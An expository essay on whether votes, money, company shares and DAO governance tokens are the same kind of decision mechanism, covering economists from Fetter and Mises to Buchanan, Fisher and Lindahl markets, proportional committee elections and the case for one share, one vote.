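# Are voting, money and shares the same kind of mechanism? Token-weighted decision rules and their limits

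## Who says that votes, money and shares are the same kind of thing, and what do they mean?

Elections, markets and company meetings all turn many people's choices into results that affect those same people. In each, a person's say rests on something countable: a ballot, a sum of money or a number of shares. Economists have described buying as a form of voting for more than a century, company law attaches votes to shares, and in the past decade or so online organisations have issued digital tokens that count as votes and can be bought and sold. Whether these are the same kind of mechanism depends largely on what "the same kind" means, and the people who compared them meant different things by it.

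### Four holdings and how they differ

A vote is a right to take part in a collective decision. In a public election, the state gives each eligible citizen one vote, for that election only. Money is whatever people generally accept in payment. Its owner influences what firms keep making by choosing what to buy. A share is a unit of ownership that a company sells to investors to raise capital. An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on the company's profits and a vote at its meetings. A governance token is a unit on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Its holders vote in a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a body whose funds and rules change by votes on that ledger.

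All four are tokens in the wide sense of countable units that give their owner some influence. They differ in how people get them, whether they are transferable (the owner can sell them or give them away), whether they are spent when used, and whether they carry a claim on profits.

| Holding | How people get it | Transferable? | Spent when used? | Claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in a public election | The state gives one to each eligible person | No | No; the next decision brings a new one | No |
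| Money | Banks create it; people earn, borrow or receive it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary share | A company sells it for capital | Yes | No | Yes |
| Governance token | The organisation sells it or hands it out | Usually | Usually not | Seldom a legal one; holders gain if its price rises |

No two rows match in every column. The governance token is closest to the share. Its claim to profit is weaker, but a rise in the token's price can partly substitute for one. *Token Weighted Crowdsourcing* (2018) models a platform where good collective decisions raise the token's price, so users share the reward in proportion to their holdings.

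The table gives the usual case, but designers depart from it. Blockworks' *Is one token, one vote a good idea?* compares governance tokens with company shares that carry extra votes or none, and the builder of the DAO in *Markets in Democracy* lets people sell their votes. *Voting Rights in Corporate Governance* (2024) recounts that companies moved to one vote per share only during the nineteenth century. Before that, they used one vote per person or rules that restricted large holders, which made a shareholder's vote more like a citizen's.

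### From the penny ballot to the dollar bill

The best-known early version of the comparison comes from Frank Fetter, an American economist of the Austrian school, which explains markets through individuals' choices. The Mises Institute's *Frank A. Fetter (1863-1949)* dates his *Principles of Economics* to 1904, though other writers cite it as 1905. Mises Wire's *The Market is True Democracy* quotes his description of the market as "a democracy where every penny gives a right of vote". Fetter was writing about the responsibilities of consumers, and he had in mind the Consumers' League, whose members refused to buy goods from unsanitary workshops. A person with a dollar can go to the theatre or buy ten dishes of ice cream. If he buys a book, more printers find work, and even burying the money is a choice, because it adds to the demand for gold.

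Fetter also compared two ways of finding out who is a good orator. A panel of judges can award a prize, or the speaker can charge fifty cents at the door. If he charges, everybody who pays votes for him, and everybody "having money but staying away" votes against him. People without fifty cents are not counted, which is strange for a democracy, and later writers had to address this.

Ludwig von Mises, the leading Austrian economist of the next generation, borrowed the line in *Socialism*, citing Fetter in a footnote. He used it to argue against workers' control of industry. Consumers already rule production, he argued, and business owners are their deputies, whom they can dismiss at once by shopping elsewhere. In *Human Action* (1949) he reversed the comparison, describing a democratic constitution as an attempt to give citizens the control over government that consumers already have over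 production.

Mises then called the comparison "imperfect", but he thought the difference favoured the market. Votes for the losing side of an election do not directly shape policy, whereas "on the market no vote is cast in vain". His examples were publishers who print detective stories for the many and lyric poetry for the few, and bakers who bake for people on special diets. He granted that the rich cast more votes, but answered that consumers' earlier votes had made them rich, since in a pure market economy people grow wealthy by serving consumers well. He was defending the inequality as fair, but his argument holds only in a pure market economy, and he himself made an exception for monopoly prices.

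Kenneth Arrow made a more abstract claim in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950). He wrote that a capitalist democracy has essentially two ways of making social choices, voting for "political" decisions and the market for "economic" ones, and that both are "methods of amalgamating the tastes of many individuals". To cover both, he defined the thing society chooses very broadly, as a social state. This is a complete description of who has which goods, who does how much work, where each resource goes and what people do collectively, including putting up statues of famous men. Each person ranks the possible social states, and a procedure turns these rankings into one ranking for society. On this view, an election and a market differ only in the procedure.

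In his later book, Arrow said he would disregard the distinction between voting and the market, calling them "special cases of the more general category of collective social choice" (quoted in Denis 2017, *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*). His impossibility theorem concerns this general category, though the economist James Buchanan disputed that it applies to markets. Arrow did note one difference in passing. The market reflects only people's tastes, meaning what they want to consume themselves, and not their values, meaning their views on how society as a whole should be arranged. For example, people who object to poverty among strangers cannot express that objection through their choice of groceries for themselves.

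In a lecture from the 1960s, the Italian legal philosopher Bruno Leoni compared votes to dollar bills in order to reject the comparison. Anthony Downs had defended majority rule on the ground that every voter should have equal weight. In *Voting Versus the Market*, Leoni (1991) said this seems the same as saying that everybody must get a one-dollar bill in order to have the same purchasing power. But after a vote of 51 to 49, he pointed out, the 51 count as if they were all 100 and the 49 count as nothing. The market equivalent would be 51 people who pool a dollar each to buy the only gadget on sale, at 51 dollars, while the other 49 do without.

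If anything, Leoni's gadget example understates the disadvantage of losing a vote. The 49 who miss the gadget can spend their dollars on something else, whereas the 49 who lose a vote have nothing left over from it and, as Leoni says elsewhere in the lecture, must often help pay for what they opposed.

### Buchanan's list of differences

Buchanan had compared voting and the market more systematically some ten years before. In an article of April 1954, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2017), he traced both to "the philosophy of individualism". But in August of that year he published "Individual Choice in Voting and the Market", which begins by calling the slogan "one dollar, one vote" at best partly apt. Buchanan (1954), in *Vote et marché*, the French translation of the August article, lists six differences between what a person faces in a pure democracy and what the same person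 faces in a perfectly competitive market. He leaves aside which of the two serves society better as a way of reaching given goals.

Buchanan argued that buyers can be more certain than voters of the result of their choice. A buyer who pays for bread gets bread, and each purchase has its own result. A voter may know exactly what every option would bring and still not know which will win, because that depends on how others vote. So while a buyer takes the combination he likes best, a voter may have reason to vote for something other than his first choice. Buchanan later softened this view in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter he wrote with Gordon Tullock, which allows that theorists may have overestimated the uncertainty by looking at single decisions. Votes come in series, and people can settle some results in advance by trading support on one vote for support on a later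 one.

Buyers treat prices as given and do not feel that they are deciding anything for society. Voters know that they are, and Buchanan expected them to rank their options differently as a result. A man may vote for the prohibition of alcohol while still buying from his bootlegger, and see no contradiction. The reason can also be self-interested. A trader who puts up a billboard when everyone is free to do so may vote to ban billboards because the ban would bind his competitors too, which he cannot achieve through his own purchases.

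A buyer is more directly responsible for the outcome than a voter. A decision will be made even if a particular voter abstains, but a buyer cannot leave the choice to others and bears its cost directly. The voter has "neither an immediately realizable and certain benefit nor an imputable cost", in the English text that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2014) reprints. Buchanan concluded that people weigh costs more carefully when they buy than when they vote. A citizen who votes for a project that brings him nothing may be public-spirited, or may just not have counted what it costs, so apparent generosity is hard to interpret. Buchanan added that the costs a buyer counts need not be the right ones for society, since they leave out effects on other people.

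A shopper can divide an income among hundreds of goods, and buying more of one normally means buying somewhat less of another. Most ballots offer options that exclude each other, and the voter cannot split the vote among them. Votes are also not scarce in the way income is, since each new decision brings a fresh one. Buchanan wrote that shopping would resemble voting only if everyone had to spend all their resources in each period on a single good, and that most of the goods now on sale would then disappear. But he attributed this difference mostly to what is being decided rather than to the ballot. Many collective decisions, such as whether to go to war, are all-or-nothing however people count the votes.

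A voter on the losing side must accept a result he voted against. Buchanan argued that this never happens in a market, because a dollar always buys what its owner chose. He acknowledged that when a firm must sell many units to produce at all, a buyer whose taste too few others share may find the product gone next year, and has in a sense lost a vote. But he maintained that the original purchase had still succeeded. This reply is weaker for someone who wanted a product that no firm ever found worth making. In that case, Buchanan answered that many proposals never reach a ballot either.

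*Power.* People come to the market with unequal incomes and to the ballot, ideally, with equal votes. The slogan "one dollar, one vote" highlights only this difference. Buchanan's main complaint was that the slogan draws attention away from the other five, which would remain even if everyone had the same income.

Buchanan's claim that markets do not coerce depends on a narrow definition of freedom, taken from the economist Frank Knight. On this definition, freedom is the absence of coercion and a lack of money is a lack of power, so a poor buyer is as free as a rich one. Readers who count poverty as a loss of freedom will reject this part of the argument, but they can still accept the rest of his list. Buchanan preferred the market for individual freedom and rational choice, but thought voting might bring out more concern for the general interest. He also held that any decision to redistribute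 power in the market has to be made by voting.

He does not discuss shares, but his list can be applied to them. Shareholders have unequal weights, as buyers do. In nearly every other respect they resemble voters, because they cannot be sure of the result, can abstain, and have to accept the majority's decision. Unlike citizens, they can also sell their shares, which is a market act with a certain result.

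### Three claims that go by the same name

Suppose that three people, A, B and C, hold 45, 35 and 20 tokens. These might be shares in a small firm, balances in a DAO or dollars. No citizen gets 45 ballots, but three party leaders might control 45, 35 and 20 seats in a chamber whose members vote as their leaders wish. A person's *weight* is the number assigned to them in the formula that turns individual choices into an outcome. Their *influence*, or voting power, is how often their choice changes the outcome. Weight and influence can differ.

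The weakest claim is that votes, money and shares resemble each other because each can be counted and gives its owner some say in a result that involves other people. Fetter needed only this claim to tell consumers that their purchases matter, and Buchanan and Leoni could accept it without giving up any of their objections.

A stronger claim is that one formula describes every version. It would take what A, B and C want, with weights of 45, 35 and 20, and return the decision of the shareholders, the DAO or the market. Arrow's work suggests this but doesn't establish it. He showed that elections and markets have the same kind of input and the same kind of output, but the rules that turn input into output could still be entirely different, and his definition of a procedure doesn't mention weights.

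The strongest claim is that votes, money and shares are equivalent. If so, A, B and C would get the same outcome whichever form their tokens took. They would also have the same incentives to say honestly what they want, learn about the options, abstain, buy more tokens or divide a holding among several accounts. None of the writers above believed this. Even Mises Wire, which calls the free market "a genuine democracy", praises it for lacking the drawbacks of political democracy, an argument that only works if the two behave differently.

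A common formula would not show that votes, money and shares are equivalent. The same arithmetic can count tokens that people keep and tokens that they give up, and people are likely to use the two quite differently. The following sections therefore test the common formula and the equivalence claim separately.

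## Can all three be written as one formula?

A formula that covers ballots, purchases and shares has to include what people hold, the messages they send, the outcome and what they hold afterwards. The list of holdings is *w*, so *w* = (45, 35, 20) when A, B and C hold those numbers of tokens. The list of messages is *m*, and a message can be a tick on a ballot paper, a shareholder's instruction or an order in a shop. An outcome function *g* takes both lists and returns a result, *g*(*w*, *m*). An updating rule then turns the old holdings into new ones. Economists already define a mechanism as a set of permitted messages plus a function from messages to outcomes, so this formula adds only the holdings and the rule that updates them.

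Suppose A supports a proposal and B and C oppose it. The table gives three ways to settle the question. In its last row, the same three people are buying a good that can be divided into any amounts, such as water from a tank.

| Rule | *w* | *m* | *g* | Holdings afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal vote | 1, 1, 1 | Yes or no | The side with more people wins | Everyone gets one vote again | No, by 2 to 1 |
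| Share vote | 45, 35, 20 | Yes or no | The side with more tokens wins | Unchanged | No, by 55 to 45 |
| Token lottery | 45, 35, 20 | Yes or no | Draw one token at random; its owner's answer wins | Unchanged | Yes, with probability 0.45 |
| Market for one divisible good | 45, 35, 20 | Tokens offered for the good | Each person's part is their tokens divided by all tokens | Spent | A gets 45%, B 35%, C 20% |

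The token lottery is the voting rule closest to a market, because influence is proportional to tokens in both. In the lottery, each token adds one percentage point to the chance that its owner's answer is chosen, so A's 45 tokens give A's answer a 45% chance. In the market, the buyers bring 100 tokens between them, so the whole good costs 100 tokens and A's 45 buy 45% of it. Under the share vote, by contrast, any two of the three can outvote the other, so C's 20 tokens matter as often as A's 45. Nobody gains by giving a false answer in the lottery, and Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that few other rules have this property.

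B and C, though, fare differently in the market than in the lottery. In the market they want the same water, so each raises the price for the other. In the lottery they want the same answer, so each has a 55% chance of getting it while holding only 35 or 20 tokens. Agreement helps people who share a decision but hurts people who compete for a good, and any theorem that equates the two mechanisms has to account for this difference.

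### A weighted sum of logarithms

A Fisher market has goods in fixed supply and buyers with fixed budgets who have no other use for their money. In equilibrium, each buyer gets the bundle they like best among those they can afford, and every good with a price above zero sells out.

Edmund Eisenberg showed in *Aggregation of Utility Functions* (1958) that such an economy behaves as if it were maximising a social welfare function. He assumed fixed incomes and utilities that are continuous, concave (so that further units never add more than earlier ones did) and homogeneous, which in the standard version of the theorem means that twice the bundle is worth twice as much. With David Gale he found the function. For A, B and C it is

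45 log *u*(A) + 35 log *u*(B) + 20 log *u*(C),

where *u* is what each person's bundle is worth to them. Under these conditions, an allocation is an equilibrium exactly when it makes this sum as large as the supply of goods allows. *Matching Markets* (2021) sets out the version for linear utilities, in which the equilibrium prices and everyone's utility are unique, although who gets which goods may not be.

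The water example shows why the logarithm produces proportional parts. If A's part is *x*, a little more water for A raises the sum at the rate 45/*x*. At the maximum this rate must be the same for everybody, or moving water from one person to another would raise the sum. So the parts stand in the ratio 45 to 35 to 20, and the common rate is 100, which is also the price. The logarithm also makes it unnecessary to compare A's satisfaction with B's. If A starts to measure satisfaction in units half as big, all of A's utilities double, but this only adds the constant 45 log 2 to the sum and doesn't move the maximum.

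With two goods, people can shift tokens from one to the other. Suppose there is one barrel of beer and one of cider. A drinks only beer, B drinks only cider, and C likes them equally. C buys whichever is cheaper until both barrels cost 50 tokens, which happens when C puts 5 tokens into beer and 15 into cider. A gets 0.9 of a barrel, B gets 0.7 and C gets 0.4, which is twice the fraction C's tokens would buy in a market for one good.

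The same sum also covers the vote. Let *p* be the probability of yes, and let each person's utility be the probability that they get the answer they want. The sum becomes 45 log *p* + 55 log (1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 0.45, the token lottery. Without the logarithms it is 45*p* + 55(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 0, the share vote. So the market, the lottery and majority rule all maximise a total weighted by the same holdings. The market and the lottery add up the logarithms of utilities, while majority rule adds up the utilities themselves. Without the logarithms, the water market would give the whole tank to A.

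This is about the strongest case for treating the three as the same, but it assumes that each voter's utility runs from 0 to 1, as if everyone cared equally about the question. A real ballot records which side people are on but not how much they care.

### Where do the weights come from?

Eisenberg and Gale needed special utilities and fixed budgets. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, found a welfare sum for competitive markets in general, including those where people arrive with goods to sell. He showed that a competitive equilibrium maximizes a suitable social welfare function, which adds up everyone's utility with a weight for each person. Each weight is the inverse of that person's marginal utility of income, the extra satisfaction they would get from one more unit of money. Rich people usually have higher weights because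 they get less from an extra unit.

Wealth therefore sets the weights, though indirectly. Jacob Goeree proved in *The Economy's Potential* (2022) that, in the economies he studied, each list of weights corresponds to exactly one equilibrium. Different endowments can lead to the same equilibrium if they are worth the same at its prices, so a person's weight depends on the value of their holdings, whether land or wheat. But the equilibrium determines the weights and prices together, so nobody can read the weights off the holdings beforehand.

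In the water market, these weights track tokens only loosely. If each person's utility is the logarithm of the amount of water they get, the Negishi weights are 45, 35 and 20. If it is the square root of that amount, the weights are proportional to the square roots of the budgets, so A's weight is only 1.5 times C's although A has 2.25 times as many tokens. Each person gets the same amount of water either way. In a market where everybody values an extra unit of money equally, the weights are all one, as *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) explains, and the equilibrium maximises the plain sum of utilities. A Negishi weight depends on how someone's utility is scaled as well as on their wealth, so it is a poor measure of how much say they have.

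Under some conditions, maximising a weighted sum of welfare works something like a vote. Climate policy modellers often use Negishi weights to find out what competitive markets would do, and *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) compares these weights with equal ones. Under certain assumptions, the best single worldwide carbon price is an average of the worldwide prices that would suit each country best. Negishi weights count each country in proportion to its endowment, while equal weights for all individuals count it roughly in proportion to its population. Lang describes the two as behaving like "one dollar, one vote" and, approximately, "one person, one vote".

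In his simulations, equal weights give a uniform carbon price about 15% higher in 2025 than Negishi weights do. Most of the difference comes from Africa, the poorest region in the model and the one that climate change harms most. Its preferred price is more than twice the Negishi-weighted one. So markets do maximise a sum of welfare, but that doesn't make the maximum desirable. Critics object that these models give more weight to a rich person's welfare than to a poor person's.

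### Selling a public decision

A market gives people separate bundles, while a vote gives everyone the same result. In *Markets for Public Decision-making* (2018), Garg, Goel and Plaut tried to use a market to make shared decisions. In their model, a group faces several yes-or-no issues at once. Each person gets an artificial currency that is good only for these issues and uses it to buy probability for the answers they want. The probability of yes on an issue is the total bought for yes. Garg, Goel and Plaut have equal budgets in mind, in keeping with one person, one vote, but their theorems allow unequal ones.

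The obvious design gives each issue one price for everybody, as a shop does with a loaf. Garg and colleagues found a case in which this works very badly. Suppose twelve households share a courtyard, and each wants to do something that annoys the other eleven, such as practising the drums. Each household values doing so at 1.1 and values stopping any one neighbour at 1. The issues are alike, so they all have the same price, and a household gains slightly more per token by spending on its own nuisance. Every household therefore spends all its tokens there, all twelve nuisances go ahead, and each household ends up with 1.1. A ban on all twelve would have given each household 11, and tossing a coin over every issue would have given each 6.05 on average.

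With *n* people and a value of 1 + ε for one's own nuisance, the loss is a factor of (*n* − 1)/(1 + ε), so it grows without limit as the group does. The loss is the same for the sum of utilities, for the worst-off person and for Nash welfare (the budget-weighted geometric mean of utilities, which is another form of the weighted sum of logarithms). It arises because people have no reason to count the benefits their purchases bring to others. A household that pays to silence a drummer, for example, also helps ten neighbours. For linear utilities, Garg and colleagues proved that the equilibria are exactly those of an ordinary Fisher market in which people care only about their own purchases. People whose utilities have diminishing returns spread their tokens more widely and lose less. Even so, in Garg and colleagues' examples with large groups, the equilibria do no better than coin tosses.

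Their remedy, pairwise issue expansion, replaces each issue with a set of goods, one for every pair of people who disagree about it, each with a supply of one. The drummer disagrees with eleven neighbours, so that issue becomes eleven goods. To get a probability α of being allowed to drum, the drummer must buy α of each, because utility depends only on the smallest amount. Each neighbour needs only the good that they dispute with the drummer, and buys the 1 − α that is left. All eleven neighbours end up with the same amount, so the purchases are consistent with a single decision, even though nobody forced the neighbours to agree.

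This changes what things cost. In the courtyard, each household spends one eleventh of its budget on stopping each of its neighbours, and all the nuisances stop. A household that wanted to drum anyway would have to buy eleven goods at one eleventh of a budget each. It would spend its whole budget to gain 1.1, when spending the same budget on stopping the others gains it 11. Opposing eleven people alone therefore costs eleven times as much as being one of the eleven.

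Garg and colleagues proved that the equilibria of this constructed Fisher market match those of the original decision problem and maximise Nash welfare. A, B and C have one issue to decide, and the market has two goods, one for the dispute between A and B and one for the dispute between A and C. B spends 35 tokens on the first good, C spends 20 on the second, and A must buy the same amount of both with 45. The only solution is for A to buy 0.45 of each good and for B and C each to buy 0.55 of theirs. The answer is yes with probability 0.45, as in the token lottery. B pays about 63.6 tokens per unit of no, C pays about 36.4, and A pays 100 per unit of yes.

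The match holds only in equilibrium and assumes that people honestly report what they want. The paper keeps this assumption because earlier work had shown that, even with two people, an efficient rule that gives no one a reason to lie must give everything to one of them. The construction also needs 2.5 billion goods if 100,000 voters split evenly on an issue. Voters would not have to see these goods, because the paper describes a procedure that shows people only their own prices, asks what they would buy and adjusts the hidden market until supply meets demand.

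### Personal prices and what the translation costs

Charging people different prices for the same public good is an older idea. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed something like it in 1919, and Duncan Foley gave it its modern form in 1970. In a Lindahl equilibrium, each person faces their own prices, and at those prices everyone chooses the same spending on public projects.

*Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (Kroer and Peters, 2025) gives a simple case in which each person likes one project that nobody else likes. Each project then receives exactly its supporter's budget, so the projects of A, B and C would receive 45, 35 and 20 tokens. If instead A cares only about a park, B only about a library, and C equally about both, the park gets 56.25 tokens and the library 43.75. C pays a fifth of the cost of each.

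*Fisher Meets Lindahl* (Tao and Zheng, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, every Lindahl equilibrium is also the equilibrium of a Fisher market with the same people and budgets, but with prices and quantities swapped. In the park example, 56.25 and 43.75 become the prices of two private goods. The personal prices become the quantities people buy, so A buys 0.8 of one good, B buys 0.8 of the other and C buys 0.2 of each, and the budgets still balance.

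But the people in the second market have different tastes. C thought a token for the park was as good as one for the library. In the private market, C wants the two goods only in equal amounts, like left and right shoes. Tao and Zheng show that perfect substitutes always turn into perfect complements in this conversion. Computer scientists value the theorem because whoever can solve one kind of problem can solve the other. Because tastes change, it does not mean that a town could replace its budget vote with a shop and get the same result from the same residents.

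The link with the sum of logarithms is also less robust for public projects. Kroer and Peters note that once a project has a limit on how much money it can absorb, maximising the sum no longer finds a Lindahl equilibrium. An equilibrium still exists and can still be fair, but they had to construct a different formula to find it.

Collective choice may be more general than the market. *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2020) gives the members of a group equal amounts of token money and lets them buy probabilities of whole social outcomes. In a town that splits evenly between two projects, each supporter pays 2 per unit of probability for their own project and nothing for the other, and each project ends up with a probability of one half. The paper then treats sharing out indivisible goods as a choice among complete allocations. For every market equilibrium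 with equal budgets, some equilibrium of the collective choice gives everyone the same utilities. This is close to what Arrow had in mind when he called the market a special case of collective choice.

The reverse does not hold, because a market's result depends on what counts as a good. In one of Gul and Pesendorfer's examples, three people share out three offices whose desks differ in quality. If the offices are sold with their desks, there is only one equilibrium. If each person already has a designated office and the better desks are sold as upgrades, there are many equilibria, although the set of feasible outcomes is the same. Somebody has to define the goods before the market opens, and we can't tell who from the holdings or the messages.

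### Electing a committee with pocket money

Conversely, voting theorists have used imaginary money to define fairness between voters. In 1894 the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed a way to elect a parliament in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. In a modern description, every voter has a bank account that fills at a steady rate. As soon as a candidate's supporters together have enough to buy a seat, they buy it for that candidate and their accounts drop to zero. Phragmén called this imaginary money "voting power".

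Peters and Skowron (2019), in *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism*, turned the idea into a test called priceability. Each voter gets one dollar to spend, only on candidates they approve. A committee passes if there is a price that meets two conditions. The voters can pay exactly that price for every elected candidate, and afterwards no losing candidate's supporters together have more than that price left.

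Take 100 voters with one dollar each, of whom 45 support party A, 35 party B and 20 party C, and ten seats to fill. At a price of 9 dollars a seat, A's voters buy five seats and have nothing left, B's buy three and have 8 dollars left, and C's buy two and have 2 dollars left. This committee passes the test because no party's voters have enough left to buy another seat. Moving a seat from A to B would fail it. B's voters could pay at most 8.75 dollars a seat for four seats, and at that price A's voters would have 10 dollars left after buying four, enough for a fifth. Peters and Skowron proved that when voters stick to party lists, the committees that pass are exactly those that the D'Hondt method elects, a formula many parliaments use to allocate seats. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2020) extends the test to projects that voters fund from a public budget.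 Casey and Elkind showed in *Justified Representation* (2025) that priceable rules which fill every seat meet a stricter standard of proportionality than researchers usually require, one that protects somewhat smaller groups.

If there is only one seat, contested by yes and no, the supporters of no can pay up to 55 dollars and the supporters of yes up to 45, so no passes the test and yes fails it. Giving voters equal dollars therefore produces majority rule when there is one seat and D'Hondt when there are ten. A Lindahl equilibrium, which starts from the same budgets, gives the lottery's 0.45 when the outcome can be divided at will. These results are good evidence for a common structure.

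However, the link between budgets and welfare no longer holds when seats can't be divided. Thorvald Thiele, a Danish rival of Phragmén's, proposed a rule that gives each voter 1 point for the first approved winner, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and elects the committee with the highest total. These sums grow much like a logarithm, so Thiele's rule is the natural counterpart of Eisenberg and Gale's formula.

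Phragmén answered with an example that Peters and Skowron adapt. There are five seats. All voters approve one consensus candidate, 3,000 of them also approve four candidates of a large party, and the other 1,000 also approve four of a small one. Phragmén's rule elects the consensus candidate, three from the large party and one from the small. Thiele's rule gives that committee 7,750 points, but gives 7,850 to the consensus candidate with all four from the large party. The small party gets no seat of its own because its voters already have the consensus candidate.

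Peters and Skowron proved that no efficient rule based only on how many approved winners each voter gets can always pass the priceability test. A committee can also pass the test and still be a poor choice. Suppose that ten voters fill ten seats, and each approves one personal favourite and ten candidates whom everyone likes. Electing the ten favourites passes, since each voter pays a dollar for one, but electing the ten shared candidates would give every voter ten approved winners instead of one.

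### What the template leaves open

Almost anything fits the template, because *g* can be any function. In a monarchy, *g* returns the king's message and ignores everybody else's. In a tennis tournament, the holdings are the rankings, the messages are the play, and the updating rule produces new rankings. So the fact that voting, buying and holding shares all fit it is almost no evidence that they are alike. The theorems are informative because each is about a specific *g*. But they apply more narrowly, since they assume that goods or probabilities can be divided freely, that people do not try to manipulate prices, and that the market is already in equilibrium.

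The updating rule matters as much as *g*. Peters and Skowron compare Phragmén's rule, which pays voters gradually, with one of their own, now known as the method of equal shares, which gives voters all their money at the start. One of their examples shows that changing only the timing of the income can change who wins. In it, 15 voters fill four seats. The first 12 voters approve candidates 1 and 2, the first ten also approve candidate 3, and the last ten approve candidates 4 and 5. Under Phragmén's rule, candidates 1, 2, 4 and 5 win. Under the method of equal shares, candidates 1 and 2 win and the next three tie. If the tie goes to candidate 3, the winners are 1, 2, 3 and 4 (or 5). According to *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (2026), the up-front budget gives stronger guarantees of proportionality because voters can hold out for purchases that give them more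 for their money.

Whether people keep the tokens they commit makes an even bigger difference. Suppose A has 45 tokens and opposes B and C, who have 55 between them, on ten questions in a row. The side that commits more tokens wins each question. If the tokens come back after every question, everyone commits everything and A loses all ten by 55 to 45. If committed tokens are gone for good, and B and C spread theirs evenly at 5.5 a question, A can put 5.6 on each of eight questions and win all eight. B and C would not spread their tokens so evenly if they saw this coming, and each side would have to guess how many tokens the other would commit to each question.

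The money in these theorems is also unusual. Buyers in a Fisher market have no use for what they do not spend, and the currency in Garg and colleagues' model is worthless after the ballot. By contrast, people who can save their money have to weigh each purchase against what they might buy later.

Shares fit the template worst. The share vote is a simple case of *g*, but none of these results covers an asset that its owner votes with, keeps and draws an income from. The template can record a dividend as money that the updating rule adds for each share held, but it does not explain why the person who receives the dividend should also have the vote.

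## Why do token systems give one vote to each token?

A decision rule could give A's 45 tokens 45 votes, the square root of 45, or a single vote, and all three would fit the same general formula. Yet most companies give one vote per share, and most DAOs give one vote per governance token. This is largely because a token system can usually identify only accounts, and one person may own several accounts while several people may share one.

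When people can split and pool tokens undetected, only votes proportional to tokens give them no reason to do either. Suppose an account with *w* tokens gets *f*(*w*) votes. If two accounts of 10 tokens together have more votes than one account of 20, anyone with 20 tokens gains by splitting them, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. If the two small accounts have fewer votes, their owners gain by pooling. Neither gains only if *f*(10) + *f*(10) = *f*(20), and the same holds for accounts of any other sizes. So two tokens must carry twice the votes of one, three tokens three times the votes, and so on.

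### Scales, caps and borrowed names

Early companies tried other rules, and large shareholders found ways around them. In a sample of American corporate charters from 1825 to 1835, more than a third gave each shareholder one vote regardless of holding (Hayden and Bodie, *One Share, One Vote and the False Promise of Shareholder Homogeneity*). Other charters used a sliding scale, so that a holder of 5 shares might have 5 votes and a holder of 100 shares only 10. Alexander Hamilton called such a scale a "prudent mean" and chose one for the first Bank of the United States, fearing that under one share, one vote a few large holders would "monopolize the power and benefits of the bank". Data on companies founded in New York up to 1825 fit the view that these scales were meant to protect small investors from controlling shareholders (Hilt, 2013, *Shareholder voting rights in early American corporations*).

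Under a scale like Hamilton's, the holder of 100 shares could put 5 shares in each of 20 names and have 100 votes instead of 10. British investors were already splitting their stock this way in the eighteenth century, dividing large blocks among temporary owners just before a company voted on its dividend or elected its directors. In response, Parliament barred shareholders in 1767 from voting until they had held their stock for six months, with exceptions for stock acquired by inheritance or marriage. Splitting became slower and riskier, because the real owner had to trust the temporary owners for half a year, but it was still possible.

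An 1877 court case shows that a shareholder could get around a cap on votes. A telegraph cable company gave one vote for every ten shares and allowed no shareholder more than 100 votes. John Pender, who also chaired a group that included the company's competitors, registered his shares under the names of several nominees, who had all held them for the three months that the company's rules required. The chairman refused to count the nominees' votes. The judge, Sir George Jessel, ruled against him, holding that a company had to go by its register of shareholders and had no right to ask who really owned the shares.

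Some companies still cap votes. *Voting in corporations* (Miller 2021) cites a study that found caps in 15% of the companies in the FTSEurofirst 300, an index of large European firms. Caps are easier to enforce where the law makes large owners disclose their holdings. Miller suggests that shareholders splitting their holdings to get around caps may have pushed nineteenth-century companies towards one share, one vote, but leaves it to historians to establish the cause.

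### A theorem about hidden owners

In Miller's model, each shareholder owns some fraction of the company and supports a resolution, opposes it or is indifferent. A voting rule uses the shareholders' names, opinions and holdings to determine whether the resolution passes, fails or ties. His condition of *reallocation invariance* requires that moving shares among people who hold the same opinion not change the result. The result must therefore stay the same if a large owner divides a block among several holding companies, or if small owners who agree with each other put their shares into a single one.

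Miller proved that a rule meets this condition exactly when its result depends only on the proportion of shares held by supporters and the proportion held by opponents. One half of the proof is immediate, because moving shares within a camp changes neither proportion.

For the other half, suppose A holds 45 shares and supports a resolution, while B holds 35, C holds 20 and both oppose it. If C's shares move to B, the result must stay the same, so 45 against 35 and 20 must give the same result as 45 against 55. If A's shares then move to D, who agrees with A but owns nothing, the result must again stay the same, so it doesn't matter which supporter holds them. Any company can be reduced in this way to one supporter, one opponent and one indifferent owner whose identities don't matter, so the rule can depend only on their totals. One vote per person, square-root weighting and caps all fail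 this test, because under each of them it matters how many people hold a camp's shares.

Miller reached the same conclusion from *merger consistency*, a condition unrelated to false names. Two companies are about to merge by exchanging stock, and their shareholders must approve a pay plan for the managers of the new firm. Merger consistency requires that if both companies would give the same answer separately, the merged company gives that answer too. Otherwise managers could hold the vote before or after the merger, whichever suited them.

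If each shareholder has one vote, two companies can each approve a plan that the company formed by merging them would reject. Suppose the same three people own shares in both companies and support the plan, and each company has two other shareholders who oppose it. Each company passes the plan by 3 to 2, but the merged company rejects it by 4 to 3. Counting shares avoids this, because people who together hold a majority of the shares in each company also hold a majority in the merged one.

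Merger consistency and the requirement that names don't matter together also force the result to depend only on the two totals. The company in which A, B and C hold 45%, 35% and 20% can be treated as a merger of two smaller ones, combined in the ratio 35 to 20. A holds 45% of each, and the other 55% belongs to B in one and to C in the other. These two companies must give the same result because names don't matter, so by merger consistency the merged company must give that result too.

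The case for counting shares is stronger because two such different starting points lead to the same rules. But merger consistency applies only if the merger changes nobody's opinion and nobody trades in the meantime, which Miller grants may be rare. The model also assumes a single class of shares. It can show why a company that gives votes to shares should give them in proportion, but not why employees or lenders get none.

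### From totals to majority rule

A rule can depend only on the two totals and still be absurd, for instance by rejecting whatever most shares support. The token lottery, which draws one token at random, also uses only the totals, although Miller's model excludes random results. Requiring a rule to resist splitting therefore doesn't determine how it should turn the totals into a decision.

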